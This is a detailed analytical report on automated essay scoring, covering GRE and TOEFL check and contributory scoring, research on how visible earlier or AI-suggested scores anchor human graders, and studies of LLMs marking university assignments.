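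In the last phase, the researchers deliberately biased the engine to simulate the effect of training it on a weaker group of test takers. Adjudications rose by 5 to 8 percent, yet the final writing scores agreed more closely with all-human scoring than before.

A biased engine disagrees with good raters more often, and each disagreement sends the essay to another human reader. With enough bias, the program would again need two people to read nearly every essay. Under check scoring, a faulty engine therefore mainly raises the cost of scoring. This is an advantage over designs in which the engine's score counts toward the essay's final score, but the protection against engine bias is incomplete, as an example below shows.

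### Choosing the threshold

If a program adjudicates a share *p* of its essays, each essay costs about 1 + *p* human readings. With *p* at 25 percent, 100,000 essays need 125,000 readings, compared with 200,000 when two people read everything. The true figure is slightly higher because some essays need a third reading. (PowerScore, a test-preparation company, puts these at under 5 percent of GRE cases.)

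The GRE's expected savings were smaller than in this example. Ramineni and colleagues predicted that 41 percent of issue essays and 47 percent of argument essays would still need more than one human score. That is about 1.44 readings per essay, a saving of 28 percent. At those rates, the 1.3 million GRE essays written in 2012 would have needed about 1.9 million readings instead of 2.6 million.

ETS could have saved far more by allowing larger gaps, as it did between two human raters, who could differ by a full point. It chose 0.5 for e-rater because the evaluation found that, at that threshold, no group of test takers had scores that differed enough to be flagged. The tighter limit thus partly served to contain e-rater's known problems with particular groups.

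A simple model shows how much less often a looser threshold would catch a rater's error. Suppose that raters' errors and the engine's errors are unrelated and each follow a bell curve, with standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.5 points respectively. These figures are invented, but they give an adjudication rate close to the one ETS predicted. The last column is the chance of flagging an essay that a rater has scored exactly one point too high or too low.

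| Threshold | Essays adjudicated | Human readings per 100,000 essays | One-point rater errors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 43% | 143,000 | 84% |
| 0.75 | 24% | 124,000 | 69% |
| 1.0 | 12% | 112,000 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 2% | 102,000 | 16% |

A one-point threshold catches only half of the human rater's one-point errors. The engine's own error is as likely to shrink the gap between the two scores as to widen it, and the essay passes when the gap shrinks.

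The 0.5 threshold does much better but raises many false alarms. In this model only about 1 percent of ratings are off by a point or more, so nearly all the second readings go to essays that the first rater scored about right. Those readings still have some value, because a second reading makes any essay's score more reliable. But 0.5 would be an expensive threshold for a program meant only to catch serious mistakes.

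A program also needs a rule for essays that the engine isn't fit to score. E-rater has advisory flags for excessive repetition, unusual length and similar problems, and a flagged essay goes to a second rater whatever the gap between the human and engine scores. In the evaluation, e-rater flagged about 1 percent of issue essays and 3 percent of argument essays, including over 90 percent of the essays that raters had given a zero.

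E-rater at first flagged essays longer than 800 words, and this limit was too low. Most of the flagged essays had between 800 and 1,000 words, and raters had given the top score to 35 percent of the issue essays and 74 percent of the argument essays in that range. ETS raised the limit to 1,000 words.

### What a check misses

Imagine that a program scores 100,000 essays and that its raters seriously misread 2,000 of them. If the engine flags 80 percent of the misread essays, it misses 400. Now suppose that the engine shares the raters' blind spot on half of the 2,000. On those 1,000 essays it makes the same mistake as the rater, so it flags none of them. It still flags 800 of the other 1,000. The program now misses 1,200 misread essays, three times as many, with an engine that performs exactly as well as before wherever it has no blind spot. (All of these figures are invented. No published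 GRE study counts misread essays in this way.)

The check may miss scores that are inflated because an essay is long. Expert raters who reviewed discrepant GRE essays for ETS concluded that e-rater tends to overvalue long ones. A second person reads the essay only when there is a gap between the first rater's score and e-rater's, so if the first rater also overvalues length, the inflated score stands.

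The engine should be compared with a second human rater, who would also miss some of the 2,000. Replacing that person with an engine does harm only if the engine's mistakes overlap more with the first rater's than another person's would. In some respects they may overlap less, because ETS researchers found that GRE raters seemed to follow conditional rules, whereas e-rater adds up weighted features. An engine is therefore probably better at catching one rater's lapse than at catching a habit shared by the whole pool.

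A testing program can't learn how many errors it misses from the essays it adjudicates, because those are only the ones with a gap between the human and machine scores. It needs people to reread a random sample of the essays that passed, without seeing the first score. Check scoring tends to leave those essays with only one human score. When ETS researchers studied e-rater on GRE essays from 2009 and 2010, only the discrepant essays had two human scores, so they had to build and judge new models against single ratings. Agreement between raters on discrepant essays is also a poor benchmark for ordinary essays, because the program selected the discrepant ones for being hard to agree on.

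A check score never enters the reported score, but it can still move the average because it determines which human scores get a second reading. Suppose many essays deserve a 4, and raters give 20 percent of them a 3, 60 percent a 4 and 20 percent a 5. An accurate engine gives each a 4.0. Under the GRE's threshold, the 3s and 5s both get second readings, the corrections cancel out, and the average stays at 4.

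If the engine is 0.6 too severe on this kind of essay, it gives each one 3.4. The rater's 3s are only 0.4 away, so they stand uncorrected. The 4s and 5s get second readings, which leave the 4s at 4 on average and pull the 5s down to about 4.5. The average reported score falls to 3.9, which is much better than the 3.7 that would result from averaging the engine's score with the rater's on every essay. But the engine's severity still lowers the reported average slightly, even though only human scores count toward it.

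### Should the engine's score count?

The argument for a contributory score, which averages the engine's score with the rater's, is that it uses information a check discards. If the rater gives a 4, the GRE procedure reports a 4 whether e-rater gave 3.6 or 4.4, although the essay given 4.4 is probably somewhat better. In the invented model behind the threshold table, a single rater's error has a standard deviation of 0.40 points. Averaging with the engine's score reduces it to 0.32, and averaging with a second rater's score reduces it to 0.28.

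Bridgeman's experiment points the same way, although its target rewarded any error that raters and e-rater share.

Another ETS study, which Wendler and Bridgeman also summarize, compared GRE essay scores with students' coursework and course grades. About 1,700 prospective graduate students wrote GRE essays and handed in two pieces of undergraduate coursework, which trained raters scored. A single rater's scores on the GRE essays correlated at 0.31 with the coursework scores. Adding e-rater raised this to 0.33, while adding a second rater raised it to 0.38. The correlation with grades in courses that required a lot of writing was 0.29 for one rater, 0.33 with e-rater added and 0.34 with a second rater added, so e-rater was nearly as useful as a second person for predicting those grades. The study used an early version of e-rater that gave too few very high and very low scores, and later versions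 may do better. Even so, the value of a machine score seems to depend on what the test is meant to predict.

*Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section* (Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman, 2017), an ETS report, argues for replacing check scoring on the GRE with a system that combines human and machine scores. It tests six methods of computing the score on six samples of essays, some from regular test sessions and some from special validity studies.

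The method needs this much attention because "contributory" can describe many formulas. Zhang mentions weighting the two scores equally or giving two-thirds of the weight to either the human or the machine. A program also has to decide whether to combine the scores for each essay or for the writing section as a whole. These choices matter most when the rater and the engine disagree. If the rater gives a 4 and the engine a 3, the essay's score is 3.5 with equal weights, but 3.67 if the human score counts double.

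The main argument for reporting only the human score is that averaging reduces random errors but passes on systematic ones. If the engine overrates a certain kind of essay by a full point, equal weighting raises the score of everyone who writes one by half a point. In a recent example, ETS found that e-rater gave AI-generated essays higher scores than human raters did, because such essays do very well on the language features e-rater measures even when their reasoning is thin. Under check scoring, an inflated machine score can bring in another reader, but it can't directly raise the reported score.

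Public trust also matters. Bridgeman argued that using the engine only as a check is nearly as accurate as combining human and machine scores, and avoids giving test users a score that comes partly from a machine. The two methods differed in accuracy by 2.2 percentage points on the stricter measure and 0.3 on the looser one.

The better design therefore depends on the kind of errors the engine makes. If they are mostly random, leaving its score out discards useful information and makes test takers' results less reliable. On the GRE, e-rater made large, systematic errors for some groups, so using the engine only as a check looks like the right choice for that test, at least until someone shows that a newer engine does not make such errors.

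My Speaking Score's *Humans vs Machines in TOEFL Speaking Scoring*, summarizing work by Davis and Papageorgiou, outlines a third option, in which the rater and the engine score different qualities and the program combines the results. A rater might judge the argument and an engine the grammar. This would use the strengths of each, but a gap between the two scores would not reveal a mistake by either, because they would measure different things.

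### What the GRE does now

Test-preparation companies disagree about whether e-rater's score now counts. PrepScholar's *How Is the GRE Essay Scored?* and Magoosh's *Who grades the GRE essays?* both tell students that the GRE averages the human and machine scores when they closely agree. PowerScore wrote that, as of 2015, only the human score counted and e-rater was used to check it.

ETS's documents support PowerScore's account for the period it describes. Wendler and Bridgeman wrote in 2014 that ETS never averages the human and machine scores, and the 2017 report still called all-human check scoring the current practice. ETS's practice since then is unclear. The 2025–26 guide says only that the scoring of an essay includes "receiving a score from the e-rater® scoring engine", and ETS's page for test takers, *Understanding Your GRE General Test Scores*, has the same wording. Neither explains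 whether ETS averages that score with the human one or uses it only as a check.

Averaging the e-rater score with the rater's may make little difference for most test takers if the threshold is still 0.5. An essay that passes the check has an e-rater score within half a point of the rater's, so an equal average moves the result by at most a quarter of a point. When there is only one essay and the score is rounded to the nearest half point, rounding removes nearly all such changes. For example, a 4 and a 4.4 average to 4.2, which rounds to 4. Averaging would matter much more if ETS had also widened the threshold. With a one-point threshold, a 4 and a 4.8 would pass without a second reading and average to 4.4, which rounds to 4.5.

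### How TOEFL combined the two scores

TOEFL writing had a contributory score of this kind, with wider thresholds. For years, test takers wrote two essays, an independent one defending an opinion and an integrated one drawing on a reading passage and a lecture. TOEFL Resources' *E-Rater Background*, on a test-preparation site, reports that one human rater and e-rater scored each essay.

E-rater was first used on the independent task. Enright and Quinlan's *Complementing Human Judgment of Essays Written by English Language Learners* describes a proposal for e-rater to supply one of the independent essay's two ratings. ETS researchers later recommended using it on both tasks, with a discrepancy threshold of 1.5 points for the independent essay and 1.0 for the integrated one.

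The scale ran from 0 to 5, so these were generous limits. If a rater gave an independent essay a 4 and e-rater gave it 2.8, the gap of 1.2 was acceptable, and with equal weights the essay's score was 3.4. On the GRE, the same gap would have brought in a second rater, and the 2.8 would not have counted. TOEFL therefore needed fewer human readings but relied more on e-rater's accuracy.

On the integrated task, the human rating had twice the weight of the machine's, according to a research article quoted by TOEFL Resources. A 4 from the rater and a 3.4 from e-rater would then give (2 × 4 + 3.4)/3, or 3.8. The extra weight makes sense for this task because a good answer has to report the lecture correctly, and a rater can judge that much better than an engine that mainly measures language and organization.

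A program can also estimate the weights from data. *Use of e-rater in Scoring of the TOEFL iBT Writing Test* (Haberman, 2011) compared several targets for the machine's prediction. One was the score that raters would be expected to give to both of a test taker's essays, so that evidence from one essay could help in judging the other. The test that ETS introduced in January 2026 has different writing tasks. According to *TOEFL iBT Technical Manual* (Manna, Li, et al., 2025), it uses human raters when the engine has low confidence in its score.

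## How seeing an earlier or suggested score changes a grader's mark

A machine score can expose a rater's mistake only if the rater has not seen the score, so the GRE hides e-rater's score from its raters. The best evidence for this precaution comes from British school exams, where researchers have compared how examiners (the British term for raters) mark with and without seeing an earlier examiner's marks.

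### Re-marking with the first marks visible or removed

Murphy (1979), in *Removing the marks from examination scripts before remarking them*, had two senior examiners re-mark photocopies of 200 exam scripts, each containing one student's written answers. Half the copies still carried the original examiner's marks and comments, and Murphy had removed them from the other half. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, reports in *Research into alternative marking review processes for exams* (2015) that the new marks correlated with the old ones at 0.94 when the examiners could see the original marks and comments and at 0.87 when they could not.

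Murphy's two halves contained different scripts, so one half may have been easier to mark consistently. Vidal Rodeiro (2007), in *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models*, avoided this problem with 200 English and 200 Classical Greek scripts from the GCSE, a national school exam. In each subject, two senior examiners each marked 100 scripts with the original marks visible and 100 without them, so that between them they marked every script once in each condition.

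| Exam | Average gap from original mark, marks hidden | Average gap, marks visible | Identical marks, hidden | Identical marks, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy's scripts | 5.51 | 2.74 | not given | not given |
| Classical Greek (out of 60) | 1.97 | 0.67 | 17% | 50% |
| English (out of 40) | 5.64 | 1.84 | 3% | 36% |

Visible marks cut the average gap by half in Murphy's experiment and by two-thirds in both of Vidal Rodeiro's subjects. They also made the senior examiners less generous on the English scripts. These examiners averaged 3.2 marks more than the original examiners when they couldn't see the original marks, but only 0.65 more when they could. Some of a first reader's leniency or severity can therefore carry over into the second reader's marks.

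Visible marks also hide disagreement between examiners. Vidal Rodeiro sent a script to the principal examiner when two marks differed by more than 10 percent of the marks available. In English, this happened to 51.5 percent of the senior examiners' scripts when the marks were hidden and 11.5 percent when they were visible. An exam board that left the marks visible could easily conclude that its examiners were more consistent than they were. This seems to have happened in a 2012 study by Billington, cited by Ofqual, in which senior examiners who checked their juniors' work with the marks in view overestimated its accuracy.

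In both experiments the examiners saw comments as well as marks, and the comments may account for part of the effect. *Examiners’ annotations*, an article from the exam organization Cambridge Assessment, says such notes let one examiner show another the reasons for a mark. A machine score alone gives no reasons, so it may influence a rater less. An LLM score with an explanation is closer to what examiners saw in the British experiments.

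### Does closer agreement mean better marking?

Vidal Rodeiro offers two explanations for the closer agreement. The second examiner may be unable to ignore the first mark, or the first examiner's notes may point out something the second would have missed, giving the second good reason to agree. To tell which matters more, researchers need a standard of accuracy other than the original mark.

Fearnley (2005), in *An Investigation of Targeted Double Marking for GCSE and GCE*, tested whether the average of two examiners' marks came closer to a senior examiner's mark than one examiner's mark did. The study used 100 scripts from each of two exams, one in English and one in business studies. The senior examiner marked clean copies, as did one group of examiners. In the other group, examiners worked in pairs, and the second in each pair could see the first's marks and comments.

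With clean copies, averaging random pairs of English marks reduced the typical error from 3.9 marks out of 54 to 3.1. With visible marks, it reduced the error only from 3.8 to 3.4. In business studies, averaging reduced the error from 5.2 to 4.5 with clean copies and left it at 6.3 with visible marks.

This comparison exaggerates the benefit of hiding the marks. In the visible-marks group, Fearnley had paired examiners deliberately, for example by matching severe ones with lenient ones. When Fearnley paired the clean-copy examiners in the same way, the gain was about 0.6 marks in each subject, compared with 0.4 and zero in the visible-marks group. The zero, in business studies, may also be due to overgenerous marking. Examiners in that group averaged 28.2 marks, against the senior examiner's 22.8, and the average of two overgenerous marks is still overgenerous. Fearnley's results therefore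 only weakly favor hiding the marks.

The study also suggests that seniority does little to protect examiners from being influenced by marks they can see. One senior English examiner marked scripts that already carried two colleagues' marks. The senior examiner's marks correlated with theirs at 0.92 and 0.96, and averaged 33.6, compared with 32.4 and 32.5 for the colleagues. Another senior examiner, who worked from clean copies, averaged 35.1. That second examiner is only one person, but nearly all the other examiners also had higher averages than the two colleagues.

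Ofqual's own experiment is the best evidence on the other side. Thirty-two examiners re-marked scripts from three exams under several procedures, and Ofqual compared the results with an estimate of each script's correct mark. A single blind re-mark was less accurate than a review by an examiner who could see the original marks. In the most accurate procedure, two examiners marked each script blind and then settled their differences by discussion. This put 86 percent of scripts within two marks of the estimate, compared with 74 percent for the original marks. Review with the original marks visible came second, about five or six percentage points behind.

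Ofqual estimated the correct marks by averaging the blind ones, which gave the blind procedures an advantage. The single blind re-mark did poorly despite this advantage, so that result is convincing, but the lead of the two-examiner procedure may be somewhat inflated.

The result was probably poor because a single blind re-mark discards everything the first examiner noticed, while an examiner who reviews the original marks has the benefit of two people's judgment. Double-scoring also has this benefit, because the program keeps both scores and can let the readers compare them after they finish. Ofqual's result is a good argument for keeping the first score, but not for showing it to the second reader in advance.

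### A wrong score from a colleague or an AI

The British examiners saw marks from other people. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether teachers treat a wrong score differently if they think it came from an AI. In an online survey, they showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers one student's exercise in the teacher's own subject, with five answers already labeled right or wrong and a score of 5 out of 10. They randomly told each teacher that either a colleague or an algorithmic grading system had given the score.

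About half the teachers saw an exercise with four right answers, which deserved an 8, so the score of 5 was too harsh. The others saw an exercise with one right answer, which deserved a 2, so the 5 was too generous. The teachers then gave their own grades, and the researchers measured how far these were from the score the exercise deserved.

| Fair score | Average remaining error, colleague's score | Average remaining error, AI's score | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
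|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the score was too harsh, teachers left more of the error uncorrected if they thought an AI had given the score. Goulas and colleagues put the increase at 22 percent (the adjusted difference of 0.30 divided by 1.38). Without adjusting for the teachers' subjects, counties and personal characteristics, the difference is 0.20, or 14 percent.

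When the score was too generous, the label made no significant difference. The estimate for this case alone is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh scores, but an analysis of both cases together found that the label's effect depended on the direction of the error.

With the harsh score, the label's effect was significant among teachers under 51 (0.46 points), those with a master's degree or doctorate (0.44), humanities teachers (0.53) and those who considered themselves good with technology (0.49). It was small and not significant among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those less confident with technology. It was somewhat larger for men (0.39) than for women (0.26), but that difference was not significant. Goulas and colleagues urge caution about these comparisons because some of the confidence intervals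 overlap. An effect can easily be significant in one half of a sample and not in the other even if it is equally large in both. Still, the results give some reason to doubt that teachers who are comfortable with technology are better at catching its mistakes.

The teachers as a group did not trust AI grading. Their average willingness to let AI grade was −1.0 on a scale from −5 to +5, but they still deferred to a harsh AI score.

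To find out why, the researchers asked teachers to rate the colleague or the AI on ability, responsibility, fairness, intent and how well they understood its reasoning. The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. For the harsh score, they attributed 73 percent of the label's effect to perceived ability and 47 percent to perceived responsibility. The percentages add up to more than 100 because they analyzed each quality separately and the ratings overlap. They conclude that teachers tend to leave a harsh AI score in place when they see the AI as competent and accountable. For the generous score, teachers rated the AI lower on all five qualities, and lower ratings were associated with stricter corrections.

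The explanation for the harsh score is doubtful. The paper reports that teachers rated the AI's ability lower than the colleague's in both cases. If the AI label lowered perceived ability, the mediation result would mean that teachers corrected less of the error when they thought the grader was less able, which is the opposite of what the researchers conclude. Goulas and colleagues call the mediation evidence only suggestive because they collected the ratings after the teachers had seen the label. The teachers had also just given their grades, so some may have chosen ratings to justify those grades.

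The experiment cannot measure anchoring because every teacher saw a score. The remaining errors look like a pull toward the 5, and Goulas and colleagues interpret them that way. But teachers who saw no score might also have missed the fair grade, perhaps because they rarely give anyone a 2. The experiment tested only the effect of the label. The preregistered plan, *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024), also had no group without a score. It listed two groups, one for each label, and did not mention analyzing harsh and generous scores separately. The main finding depends on that analysis, so it needs replication.

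The task was also very different from essay scoring. The teachers could work out the fair score by counting the right answers, while an essay rater has to weigh qualities that can't be scored from a checklist. Goulas and colleagues note that ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue might make graders rely more on an AI or judge more independently. They tested only one wrong score, three points from the fair one. A smaller error, or one near a pass mark, might produce a different result.

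### Raters who can see a machine score

*Scoring with the computer* (Attali, Lewis and Steier, 2013) reports the experiment closest to double-scoring. Experienced raters scored GRE essays under several conditions, including one in which they could see automated scores. Seeing those scores made the raters' own scores more reliable, but also more similar to the machine's.

If several raters all move toward the same machine score, they will agree better with one another even if none of them has read the essay more carefully, so a program could mistake the first result for an improvement in the raters' judgment. The gain may still be real if the machine score is accurate, since the raters are using good information. But the program already has that information, and it learns less from the raters about what the engine may have missed. Attali and colleagues were looking for ways to make human scores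 more distinct from the engine's, but showing raters the machine score made them less distinct.

Two registered trials would measure the effect of a visible AI suggestion more directly, but their registry entries list no results. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025), in *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, planned to have 1,500 teachers grade short examples with no AI suggestion, an AI grade, or an AI grade and a brief explanation. Some of the AI grades would be wrong, so the trial could show whether an explanation helps teachers tell correct AI grades from incorrect ones. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026), in *Teacher Biases and AI*, planned to have 3,000 teachers mark real handwritten work. A third would have no AI, a third an ordinary chatbot, and a third an assistant designed to be either fair or harsh.

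People do not always stick to a number they have already seen. In *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review*, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2024) asked 108 researchers to review an invented scientific paper. One group first saw a chart that made the results look weak, and scored the paper lower. The experimenters then told this group the chart had failed to load properly, showed them the correct version and let them revise their scores. The revised scores were about the same as those of a control group that saw the correct chart from the start.

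This null result is only partly relevant to essay scoring. Any anchoring would have been to the reviewers' own earlier scores, which they had an obvious reason to change, whereas a rater who sees a wrong machine score usually gets no sign that it is wrong. The faulty chart had also lowered scores only moderately, so a small remaining effect would have been hard to detect with 108 people. Liu and colleagues cite mixed results on the influence of other people's scores. In one experiment, 47 percent of reviewers changed their scores after seeing those of fictitious colleagues, but a trial at a large machine learning conference found no sign that reviewers followed one another in discussion.

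### What a visible score would do to double-scoring

The effect on a testing program depends on how far raters move toward the score they see. If they move halfway, the gap between the two scores shrinks by about as much as it did with visible marks in Murphy's experiment. For example, when the engine gives a 5 to an essay that deserves a 3, a rater who would have given it a 3 gives it a 4 instead. If the program brings in another reader only when scores differ by more than one point, the original two-point gap would have brought one in, but the one-point gap does not.

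Adding the same assumption to the earlier invented model of GRE check scoring improves the agreement statistics but makes the check worse at catching rater errors. With hidden scores and a threshold of 0.5, the program adjudicated 43 percent of essays and flagged 84 percent of those that a rater had misjudged by a full point. If raters see the machine score and move halfway toward it, the program adjudicates only 12 percent of essays and flags 50 percent of the misjudged ones.

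In this model the raters' scores become more accurate, because each is an equal average of the rater's own judgment and the engine's. But the program could get the same benefit by hiding the machine score from raters and averaging the two scores itself. It would then know how much weight the engine had, and it could still use the gap between the scores to find mistakes.

When raters can see the machine score, the program no longer controls how much weight that score carries. Suppose raters move halfway from their own score toward the machine's. A machine score meant only as a check, with no weight, would then make up half of the rater's score. In a program that averages the human and machine scores equally, the machine score's weight would rise from one-half to three-quarters. If the engine overrates some kind of essay by a full point, test takers who write that kind of essay would gain 0.75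 points instead of 0.5. Raters are also unlikely to all move equally far, so the engine would influence some test takers' scores more than others'.

### Keeping the scores independent

The first precaution is to hide the earlier score, as Texas does, along with anything that might reveal it. The rater should not see comments, highlighting or warning flags from an earlier reading, because these can guide attention even when the score is hidden. If the scoring engine is an LLM, the program should also leave the rater's score out of the model's input, because it can sway the model's evaluation.

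The program should also hide from raters that they are giving a second reading. Under check scoring, a second reading usually means that the engine disagreed with the first rater, and a rater who knows this may look for a problem or try to guess the earlier score. The evidence for this precaution is indirect. Ofqual surveyed 31 examiners who review marks that schools challenge, and 17 said they were mainly looking to confirm the original marks. Others said they marked the work afresh, although all had the same basic task. Knowing that a reading is a review thus seems to affect what examiners do, though not all in the same way.

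Programs can avoid this by putting second readings, unlabeled, in the same queue as first readings. At the adjudication rates ETS researchers predicted for the GRE, about 30 percent of all human readings would be second or later ones. A rater given an essay from this mixed queue would have little reason to suspect a discrepancy.

The software should lock each human score when the rater submits it, before anyone compares it with another score, and store any later change separately. Agreement statistics should use the locked scores, since revised ones would make the raters look more consistent than they were. A grading tool for teachers could likewise ask for the teacher's own grade before showing the suggested one.

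Discussion can help once both scores are on record. Vidal Rodeiro cites Massey and Foulkes's argument that the further apart two markers' scores are, the more likely one marker has seen something the other has not. Averaging the scores would then keep part of a mistake that discussion could correct. This may be why discussion after blind marking did so well in Ofqual's experiment.

Hiding the earlier marks costs money mainly because more scripts need adjudication. It didn't slow the marking itself in Vidal Rodeiro's study, where examiners marked five or six scripts an hour whether or not they could see the earlier marks. At the adjudication rates for senior examiners in English, 10,000 scripts would produce about 5,150 adjudications with hidden marks and 1,150 with visible ones. The principal examiners settled about five an hour, so the difference would take 800 hours of their time. A live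 exam should need less of this time, because its examiners get fuller training in the common standard than Vidal Rodeiro's did. A program that cannot afford the extra adjudication would do better to raise its discrepancy threshold than to show raters the earlier scores, because its staff would at least know how large a disagreement they were accepting.

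## Grading tools that propose a grade to the teacher

Grading tools for teachers show a suggested grade, often with reasons, before the teacher decides, whereas testing programs hide the machine score until the rater has finished.

Jisc, a UK body that supports technology in colleges and universities, began a year-long pilot of such tools in 2025. According to Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* (2026), some participants use products built for education, such as TeacherMatic and Graide, and others use general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Graide, which does not use an LLM, looks for patterns linking features of students' work to comments the teacher has already made, then recommends similar comments on new work. The teacher is therefore checking suggestions based on their own earlier judgments, which is not the case with a chatbot.

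| Step | Blind double-scoring | Suggested grade |
|---|---|---|
| Who reads first | Either reader, since neither sees the other's score | The tool |
| What the human grader sees | The essay and the rubric | The essay, the rubric, the proposed grade and often the reasons for it |
| What a disagreement triggers | Another reader, if the gap exceeds the threshold | Nothing beyond the teacher's own correction |
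| What record remains | Two independent scores and any adjudication | A final grade, and perhaps the proposal |

The last two rows show the most serious problems. When a teacher disagrees with the tool, they enter a different grade and nobody else reads the essay. If a teacher accepts a proposed grade but would have given a different one without it, there is no record of that other grade, even in software that stores every proposal.

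### The case for the tools

In most classrooms, though, one teacher grades alone, with no blind second reading or other check. A tool that catches some of that teacher's mistakes could be an improvement even if it introduces a few errors of its own.

These tools are usually promoted as saving teachers time, but the evidence for this is thin. Jisc tested whether AI could reduce the marking workload, but its account of the pilot gives no timings. Jisc does note that some teachers may only glance at the essay and the AI's comments before clicking "next". This is understandable, because checking everything carefully saves little work. Tom Moule, an AI specialist at Jisc, suggested in Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (2026) that the benefit may be richer and quicker feedback for the same effort.

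The case for using AI to write feedback is stronger than the case for using it to propose grades. In a study supported by ai@cam (2026), a University of Cambridge initiative, AI comments on students' work were three to eight times as long as the original assessors'. When the researchers kept them to a similar length, staff and students found it hard to tell them from human comments. Longer comments are not always better, but many students get very little feedback. Moule (2026), in *Formative First*, advises institutions to begin with formative assessment, which helps students improve and does not count toward a grade. A wrong suggestion also does less harm there.

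An LLM can be very consistent when it marks the same work repeatedly. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, had three LLMs mark 165 assignments five times each. Depending on the model, 87 to 99 percent of the assignments received the same degree class every time. This consistency reduces one source of unfairness between students, although a model can repeat a mistake just as consistently.

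Tools might also help inexperienced graders most, since they have the most to learn from a good second opinion, but the best test of this idea did not involve essays.

### Tutors and non-tutors with AI advice

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 95 people to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for example by crediting the student's effort instead of just saying "good job". Forty-seven were trained tutors and 48 were members of the public recruited online. Each person judged 20 responses with no AI and 20 under each of four AI displays: a label (effective or not), the label with written reasons, the label with key passages highlighted, and the label with both. The researchers chose the items so that the AI, a version of GPT-4, was right on 16 of every 20.

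People were slightly more accurate with the AI than without it. Tutors were right 70 percent of the time alone and 70 to 73 percent with the AI, depending on the display. Non-tutors improved from 71 percent to between 74 and 77 percent. Accepting every suggestion would have made both groups right 80 percent of the time.

The tutors lost accuracy mainly by overriding correct advice. When the AI was right, they answered wrongly on 16 to 21 percent of items, compared with 8 to 13 percent for non-tutors. Their skepticism helped somewhat when the AI was wrong, as they gave the same wrong answer on 65 to 75 percent of items, compared with 76 to 84 percent for non-tutors.

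Without the AI, the tutors were no more accurate than the non-tutors, and they were younger, with an average age of 22 compared with 39, so the results should not be read as a comparison of experts and novices. Confidence in one's own judgment is a handicap on a task where experience gives no advantage, but essay grading may be different. The study also did not establish that non-tutors benefited more, because the difference between the two groups' gains was not statistically significant.

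Written reasons made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, while highlighting had no clear effect on this. Neither significantly improved accuracy. People spent 10 to 13 seconds on an item with either kind of explanation, compared with about 7 without any AI. These times are a poor guide to grading a four-page essay, but the result casts doubt on tools whose makers present explanations as the safeguard.

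### Why acceptance rates prove little

Schools and vendors cannot validate a grading tool by measuring how often teachers accept its suggested grades, or how closely final grades match the suggestions, because the suggestions have already influenced the final grades.

Let H be the grade a teacher would give alone, M the tool's grade, and w the fraction of the distance that the teacher moves toward M. Then

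final grade = H + w(M − H)

final grade − M = (1 − w)(H − M)

If the teacher moves halfway from their own grade to the tool's proposed grade M (w = 1/2), the recorded disagreement is half the real one. If the teacher simply adopts M (w = 1), the agreement is perfect even for a tool that picks grades at random. The school sees only M and the final grade, so it cannot tell whether they agree because the tool grades well or because the teacher deferred to it.

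Chen and colleagues' experiment shows the size of the problem, because it includes answers from people who could not see the AI's. Their error rates imply how often people's answers matched the AI's in each condition:

| Group | AI display | Correct answers | Answers matching the AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors | None | 70% | 70% |
| Tutors | Label, reasons and highlighting | 73% | 82% |
| Non-tutors | None | 71% | 73% |
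| Non-tutors | Label, reasons and highlighting | 77% | 90% |

Among non-tutors, agreement with the AI rose by 17 points, but accuracy rose by only 5. A company that judged the AI by how often its suggestions were accepted would have reported 90 percent, though the AI was right 80 percent of the time.

Much of the extra agreement was on items the AI got wrong. People working alone gave the same wrong answer as the AI on a little over half of these items, and when they could see its answer, they did so on about two-thirds to five-sixths. These items were already harder for people, who erred on only about a quarter of the items the AI got right.

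A low acceptance rate is no more informative, since the tutors rejected plenty of correct advice.

A simple remedy is for the software to hide its suggested grade on a random sample of essays until the teacher's grade is locked, and then compare the two. If the grades matched exactly on 60 percent of 200 such essays, the school would know the true agreement rate to within about 7 percentage points. It could then apply the same statistics and limits that testing programs use for scoring engines. To measure how well teachers catch mistakes, the school could also plant some wrong suggestions, as long as it corrected the grades before students saw them.

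### Three models at three universities

The school would have to do this work itself, because results from elsewhere may not apply. Corsi and colleagues collected 761 psychology assignments that the University of Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan University and the University of Nottingham had already marked for students' degrees. In March 2026 they had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark the same assignments using written instructions but no sample essays. They used a fifth of the assignments to compare 27 versions of the instructions and the rest to test the best version for each model.

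Agreement was moderate at best. Averages of the three models' marks produced the highest QWK at each university, but these were only 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan, all below the customary minimum of 0.70. Averaging did not reliably improve on the best single model. Among the single models, GPT-5.4 had the highest QWK at Cambridge and the lowest at the other two universities.

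Changing the instructions affected Gemini's accuracy much more than GPT's. Across the 27 versions, Gemini's typical error ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 marks out of 100, while GPT's ranged from 8.8 to 9.5. Including the university's full rubric made Gemini's marks less accurate and made little difference to the other models. The best version also differed between universities, but this is the weakest finding because the Cambridge comparison used only 27 assignments and, as the researchers acknowledge, may reflect chance.

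All three models pulled marks toward the middle. They gave work that had earned less than 50 about 12 marks too many, and first-class work (70 and above) about 12 too few. When human markers put two assignments 10 marks apart, the models put them only about 3 apart. Cardiff University's *GenAI cannot accurately mark essays in higher education* describes the same compression in another study, in which one essay's machine and human marks differed by 40. In that study, the LLMs' average marks were usually higher than the human average, whereas Corsi and colleagues' models gave lower marks on average. A correction fitted at one university could therefore increase marking errors at another.

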